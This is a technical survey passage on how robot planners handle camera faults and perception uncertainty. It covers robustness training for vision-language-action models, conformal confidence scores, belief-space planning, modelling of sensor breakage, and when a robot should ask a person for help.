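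Extra training raised π0's average success from 62.6% to 76.6% across 17 disturbances to images, instructions, movements and surroundings. Success without any disturbance stayed about the same (96.0% before and 95.5% after). With a tenth of the pixels dead, success rose from 21% to 94%, and with heavy noise it rose from 51% to 94%. When the training disturbances were chosen at random, average success was 61.8%, slightly below that of π0 without extra training.

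In tests of a real robot arm picking up a bowl under disturbances, RobustVLA succeeded 92.5% of the time after training on 25 demonstrations, compared with 37.5% for π0. With 100 demonstrations, RobustVLA succeeded 95% of the time and π0 65%, so more data closed only part of the gap.

The gains were much smaller for a disturbance left out of training. When something pushed the simulated arm, success rose only from 37% to 41%. This fits the LIBERO-RIG finding that training protects mainly against the faults it includes.

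Guo and colleagues assume that a disturbance doesn't change which movement is right. This is reasonable for a speckled picture in which the bowl is still visible. If the bowl isn't visible, the right response may be to stop, but this training never demonstrates stopping.

### Whether the planner learns of the repair

Most of these methods don't pass information about the fault to the software that acts on the image. REDACT's controller receives the combined description but not the number of dropped regions, even though that number can be used to detect some faults well. CRT outputs an ordinary image without marking the restored areas. RobustVLA is designed to produce the same movement whether or not the input is faulty. MINT flags a camera as missing when it has no prediction for it, but an accepted prediction replaces the missing view, and the VLA handles it like a real image.

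This could be dangerous for a planner that asks for help. The following is an argument with invented numbers, not a test result.

Suppose a water drop on the lens hides a bowl on the counter. In the restoration network's training images, 70% of the bowls in such places were plastic and the rest were metal, so the network fills in a plastic bowl. The detector receives a sharp image of a plastic bowl and assigns "plastic" a confidence of 0.97. The correct confidence is 0.70, because the damaged image contains no information about the material. Without the repair, the detector might have given 0.55, and a planner that received this number could have asked for help. Instead, the robot goes ahead and puts metal in the microwave in 30 of every 100 such scenes.

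A restoration network works only from the damaged image and its training, so it can make the surviving information easier to use but can't add facts about the kitchen in front of the robot. When black lines cover half of an image, the rows between them still show nearly everything, so higher confidence after the repair is justified. When a black square covers the only bowl, the network fills the gap with a guess based on other scenes.

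Nobody appears to have measured a planner's confidence on restored images. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues report only success rates. The closest evidence is the earlier test by Suh and colleagues, in which the arm succeeded more often but also disturbed more objects when they replaced a black image with an average view.

The software could send the planner a map of the repaired areas along with the image. The planner could then treat the material of any object in those areas as unknown, which would keep both "plastic" and "metal" among the options. An owner could also calibrate the planner on repaired images, as with images from any other faulty camera, so that the cut-off allows for bowls invented in the repair.

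## Looking again, planning under doubt and asking a person

If the perception module passes its uncertainty about the scene to the planner, the robot can look again before it moves, or choose steps that work even if the most likely description of the scene is wrong.

### Separate scores for the picture and the plan

Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, give a robot one score for how well it has read the picture and another for how good its plan is. Their main test is driving. LLaVA, an open VLM, receives a picture of the road and an instruction such as "turn right at the traffic light", and writes a plan of a few steps.

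The right remedy for a robot's doubt depends on its cause. In one example picture, shadow and a blocked view make a pedestrian hard to see, so a better picture would help. In another, the view is clear but the instruction mentions a traffic light that isn't there, so more pictures wouldn't help. KnowNo's confidence scores don't distinguish these cases.

The calibration set for the perception score is 542 pictures from Carla, a driving simulator, with 3,000 labelled objects. As in KnowNo, each object's calibration score is 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right label. For a new object, the software computes

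perception score = share of calibration scores below (1 − second-highest confidence)

Suppose the model gives 0.90 to "car" and 0.06 to "truck". If 97% of the calibration scores are below 0.94 (1 minus the confidence in "truck"), the perception score is 0.97. The formula uses the second-highest confidence because a cut-off there leaves only the top label in the prediction set. Bhatt and colleagues then treat 97% as a lower limit on the chance that "car" is right.

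For the plan score, LLaVA answers yes or no when asked whether its own plan follows the rules. The software compares LLaVA's confidence in "yes" with a calibration set of 400 simulated scenes. A model checker (a program that tests a plan against logical rules) has judged the plans in those scenes by ten traffic rules, such as never moving forward at a red light. Running the model checker for every plan on the road would be slow, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of facts in the rules.

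The plan score and the perception score both have a threshold of 0.7. If the plan score is lower, the robot doesn't carry out the plan. If the perception score is lower, the robot turns its camera, switches to another camera, or waits briefly and takes a new picture, repeating this until the score reaches the threshold. Acting to see better is called active sensing.

### Fifty driving scenes

Bhatt and colleagues tested the system on 50 real scenes from their own ground robot and from nuScenes, a public collection of road recordings. They also fine-tuned LLaVA on 800 simulated pictures, using only plans that the checker had approved.

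| Version of the planner | Average perception score | Average plan score | Chance that a plan follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one look | 0.842 | 0.279 | – |
| Original model, looking again | 0.936 | 0.306 | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all pictures, looking again | 0.936 | 0.931 | 93.3% |
| Fine-tuned on clear pictures only, looking again | 0.936 | 0.955 | 95.9% |

Most of the improvement in the plans came from the fine-tuning. Looking again raised the perception score, but that was nearly guaranteed because the loop discards every picture that scores below 0.7.

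A simulator test with different thresholds gives better evidence. At a threshold of 0.5, the model labelled 63% of objects correctly and the robot took 0.3 extra looks on average. At 0.7, the figures were 84% and 1.2 looks, and at 0.9 they were 95% and 3.6 looks. Looking again does seem to help, but it takes more time as the threshold rises. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/19 and the numbers of looks are multiples of 1/17, which suggests the test was small.

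In the 50 real scenes, the best version produced four plans that broke a rule. All four had plan scores below 0.7, so the threshold would have stopped them. Bhatt and colleagues present this as a drop in violations from 8% to 0%. They don't say how many good plans the threshold also rejected. At most 46 plans passed it, so even with no violations among them, the true rate could still be about 6%.

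The calibration pictures are simulated and the test pictures are real, which puts exchangeability in doubt. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the two kinds are identically distributed, because a plot of the model's confidences looks the same for both. But the plot includes only correct predictions, so it wouldn't change if fog made half the labels wrong and left the confidence in the others unchanged.

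### A cut-off chosen after seeing the picture

Conformal prediction lets the user pick any error level, as long as they do so before seeing the new case. Bhatt and colleagues instead look at the new picture first, choose the cut-off that leaves one label, and then calculate the matching error level.

A hypothetical detector shows what can go wrong. It has only two labels, and its calibration set has 50 clear pictures and 50 dim ones.

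| Pictures | Confidence in the top label | Top label right | Perception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.98 | 49 of 50 (98%) | 0.99 |
| Dim | 0.60 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 0.79 |

For a dim picture, the second-highest confidence is 0.40, so the software counts the calibration scores below 0.60. There are 79 (49 from clear pictures and 30 from dim ones), which gives a score of 0.79. That score is correct as an average over all pictures, but the top label in a dim picture is right only 60% of the time. The conversion therefore replaced the detector's accurate confidence of 0.60 with a less accurate one. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot would act on the dim picture without looking again.

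Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, explain that a user who changes the level after seeing the prediction sets loses the guarantee. They propose a guarantee that holds for all levels at once but is slightly less accurate. With 542 independent cases, it lowers every coverage estimate by about six percentage points. This protects an engineer who picks a level after studying the calibration results, but it doesn't help when the level depends on the new picture, because the dim picture would still score 0.79 even with a million calibration pictures.

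A newer method, from Gauthier, Bach and Jordan's *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025), comes closer to what Bhatt and colleagues need. The user fixes the size of the prediction set, and the method computes the error level from the data. It divides each label's score by the average of the calibration scores with that score included. The result is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 for the right label. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that e-values let the user choose the error level after seeing the data, which the usual ranking of scores doesn't allow.

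With sets of one label, this method gives the invented detector an error level of about 27% for clear pictures and 44% for dim ones, or reliabilities of about 73% and 56%. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore make the robot look again only when the picture is dim. The 73% figure greatly understates the detector's reliability on clear pictures. The guarantee is also approximate and applies to the average over pictures, so it doesn't ensure 56% reliability for any particular dim picture.

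### A loop with no exit

Bhatt and colleagues don't limit how many times the robot can look, and they include no step for asking a person. If the camera goes black and the score stays low, the robot keeps taking pictures forever. That is acceptable for a parked robot but not for a car in traffic.

Taking another picture with the same camera is the weakest of the three options, because a frozen stream returns the same picture with the same score. Switching to another camera could end the loop.

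Repeating until the score passes can also make the robot accept a bad picture. If each look at an unreadable scene has an independent 10% chance of scoring above 0.7 by accident, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten looks will do so. Limiting the number of looks would deal with both problems. Since the robot needed only 1.2 extra looks on average at the 0.7 threshold, a limit of five would probably interrupt few runs with a working camera.

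### Keeping several scenes in mind

A robot can also keep a belief state, which gives a probability for each possible state of the scene, and update it as sensor readings arrive. The planner then chooses actions partly for what they will reveal. In *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019), a robot pulls open a drawer to find out whether an object is inside.

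The order of actions can matter too. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) describes a robot that has to paint widgets and reject flawed ones. A flawed widget has a visible blemish, which paint hides without fixing the flaw. The robot therefore has to inspect the widget before painting it. The inspection misses 10% of blemishes and never reports one that isn't there.

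Someone has to supply numbers like that 10%. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey named after the standard mathematical model for such problems, lists accurate sensor models among the main challenges.

*Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) presents BKLVA, a planner that mostly avoids numerical confidence values. It records each fact about the scene, such as "the cup is empty", as known to be true, known to be false, or unknown. GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI, assigns these labels from the robot's pictures.

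The planner may schedule a look only at something unknown. The result can't be known beforehand, so the software gives the planner two versions of the action. For a look inside a drawer, one version finds it empty and the other finds something inside. The planner picks the version that suits its goal, and if the robot looks and finds otherwise, it plans again.

Zhao and colleagues tested this in a simulation made from real photographs, with ten runs per task. In the hardest task, the robot had to find sealed boxes, weigh them and throw away the empty ones, which takes at least 14 steps. These are the success rates:

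| Method | Move cups, everything visible | Clear out a drawer | Weigh sealed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM plans directly | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| VLM describes the scene, LLM plans | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| VLM labels the facts, LLM plans | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| BKLVA | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Ten runs are few, but seven successes against none is unlikely to be chance. In a separate demonstration, which had no comparison, Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, had the task of finding and removing empty cups. It had to look into each cup from above because the contents weren't visible from the front.

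BKLVA's planning model assumes that observations are exactly correct, and a known fact never becomes unknown again. If a dark picture leads GPT-4o to mark a drawer as empty, the planner can't schedule a second look, though a later picture taken for another reason might correct the mistake. One prompt suggests counting a container as empty if "you see only a single color inside", and an all-black picture fits that description. Zhao and colleagues didn't test camera faults, so how often this would happen is unknown.

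### One plan for every likely scene

Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, keep a probability for each fact. Their system, RoVLaP, looks for a single plan that works in every likely scene:

1. It asks a VLM about each fact, for example "Is the cabinet currently open?", and reads the internal probabilities of yes, no and unknown. If "unknown" is the likeliest answer, the look leaves the belief unchanged.
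2. Otherwise, it multiplies the old odds by the odds from the new look. If the belief is 50% and two looks each give 80%, the odds become 4 to 1 and then 16 to 1, or 94%.
3. It ranks the possible scenes by probability, leaves out the impossible ones, and collects scenes from the top until their total reaches a chosen threshold.
4. It searches for a plan that reaches the goal from every scene it has collected.

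Suppose the robot has to take a bowl to the sink. It estimates a 70% chance that the bowl is in the closed cabinet and a 90% chance that its gripper is empty. If the two facts are independent, the four possible scenes have probabilities of 63%, 27%, 7% and 3%. With a threshold of 85%, RoVLaP collects the first two, which total 90% and both have an empty gripper. The plan must work wherever the bowl is, so it begins by opening the cabinet.

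Azran and colleagues describe a similar task in which planners that trusted a single reading of the picture kept heading for a bowl they couldn't see. They tested three methods on simulated household jobs, all with GPT-4.1:

| Method | Simple jobs | Medium jobs | Hard jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM writes the plan | 20.0% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| VLM supplies one description, ordinary planner plans | 40.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
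| RoVLaP | 86.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% |

The percentages are consistent with 15, 14 and 9 trials, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but RoVLaP did best at every level. It also needed about two planning calls per job, compared with 4 to 17 for the others. On the medium and hard jobs, its first plans were valid no more often than those of the planner with one description, so its advantage there must have come from how it updated its belief and replanned.

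Azran and colleagues left out the kinds of job on which their planning software sometimes hung, regardless of how well any method performed. This is fair for comparing the methods, but in a kitchen a hang would also count as a failure.

They also prove that the robot will find a working plan after a limited number of looks if every informative look favours the truth by some minimum amount. For example, eight looks are enough when there are 20 facts, all visible each time, the threshold is 90% and each look favours the truth by at least 60 to 40.

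A broken camera violates that condition, and looking again then does harm. If a frozen picture gives an 80% chance that the counter is empty, five looks at it produce odds of 1,024 to 1, although the robot has learned nothing since the first look.

### Three empty looks

The solution is to have the robot treat the camera's condition as uncertain too. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a bowl is on the counter. A working camera misses the bowl in 5% of looks and never reports one that isn't there. There is a 2% chance that the camera is broken, and a broken camera always reports an empty counter. The robot looks three times and sees nothing.

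A planner that ignores breakage treats the three looks as independent. The chance of missing the bowl three times is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so the chance that the bowl is there becomes

0.8 × 0.05³ ÷ (0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2) ≈ 0.05%

A planner that allows for breakage has four cases to consider:

| Camera | Bowl | Chance beforehand | Chance of three empty looks | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | There | 0.784 | 0.000125 | 0.0001 |
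| Works | Not there | 0.196 | 1 | 0.196 |
| Broken | There | 0.016 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Broken | Not there | 0.004 | 1 | 0.004 |

The products add up to about 0.216, and the two cases with a bowl contribute 0.0161. The chance that the bowl is there is therefore about 7.4%, roughly 150 times the first planner's figure. If the robot is about to put a hot pan on that spot, the first planner's figure implies that it will hit the bowl once in 2,000 such situations, but the real rate is about once in 13.

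After one empty look, the two planners nearly agree, at 17% and 22%. The difference grows with more looks because the same camera fault can spoil all of them, so they are not independent. After ten empty looks, the careful planner's figure is still 7.4%. Almost all the remaining doubt is then about the camera, so more looks through it would help little.

The robot needs a different kind of evidence to reduce that doubt. If a second camera has the same error rates and breaks independently of the first, one empty look through it lowers the chance from 7.4% to about 0.6%.

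The robot can also test the camera by holding its gripper in front of the lens, and it can learn more about the bowl this way than by looking at the counter again. Suppose that a working camera detects the gripper 95% of the time and a broken one never does. If the camera detects the gripper, it works, and the chance that the bowl is there falls to 0.05%. If it doesn't, the chance that the camera is broken rises from 9% to 67%, and the chance that the bowl is there rises to 54%.

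The belief state includes only the faults someone has put into it. This model has no state for a frozen camera, which would keep reporting a bowl if it froze while the bowl was in view. If a cereal box hides the bowl, every look from that position fails even though the camera works. Moving the camera helps in that case, and the model should treat looks from the same position as related.

The 2% can be a rough guess. Even a rough guess is better than zero, which rules out breakage however many strange readings arrive. If the chance of breakage were 0.5% instead, the answer after three looks would be about 2%, still far above 0.05%.

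### What to ask

Suppose hitting the bowl is 100 times as bad as bothering someone with a question. The robot should then ask whenever the chance of hitting it is above about 1%. It would ask at 7.4% but not at 0.05%, so a planner that ignores the possibility of a broken sensor gets the probability wrong and also fails to ask.

KnowNo asks what the person wants done. If the robot is unsure about the scene, it should ask what is there, for example, "I can't see a bowl on the counter. Is there one?" Asking "Shall I put the pan on the counter?" is riskier, because the person may say yes, assuming the robot can see the bowl. The robot could choose its question using separate perception and plan scores, like those of Bhatt and colleagues, and ask about the scene when the perception score is low and about the plan when the plan score is low.

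A person's answer about the scene is another sensor reading, and it can be wrong. If someone in the kitchen overlooks a bowl 2% of the time and never reports one that isn't there, their "no" lowers the chance that there is a bowl from 7.4% to about 0.2%. A remote operator's "no" adds no information if the operator is relying on the same broken camera. To check whether the picture is frozen, the robot could wave its gripper in front of the camera and ask the operator whether the picture moves.

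The software then has to add the answer to the scene description or the belief state and plan again. If it only carries out the next step, the description or belief state will still contain the old mistake at the step after that.

### If nobody answers

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that a person answers when the robot asks for help. Its kitchen robot asked a question at 67% of steps, so if one question in ten went unanswered, about 6.7% of steps would stall. The guaranteed rate of correct plans for a single step would then fall from 85% to about 78%.

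Among the newer planners, BKLVA gives up on the goal if it finds no plan, while RoVLaP lowers its confidence threshold until some plan exists. Lowering the threshold is reasonable in a simulator, but it means that the robot accepts more risk when the scene is hardest to read. A robot in a home needs a minimum confidence below which it won't act.

A sensible rule is to wait a set time for an answer, treat silence as a no, and then do something that is safe in every likely scene. For an arm with an empty gripper, that usually means stopping. An arm holding a hot pan has to put it somewhere, and the best place may be the hob it came from. The arm can retrace its path using its joint readings instead of the camera, although someone may have stepped into the way. A drone has a limited battery, so it needs to choose a landing place while it can still reach one.

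If the person answers an hour later, the robot should check the scene again before using the answer, because the counter may have changed in the meantime.
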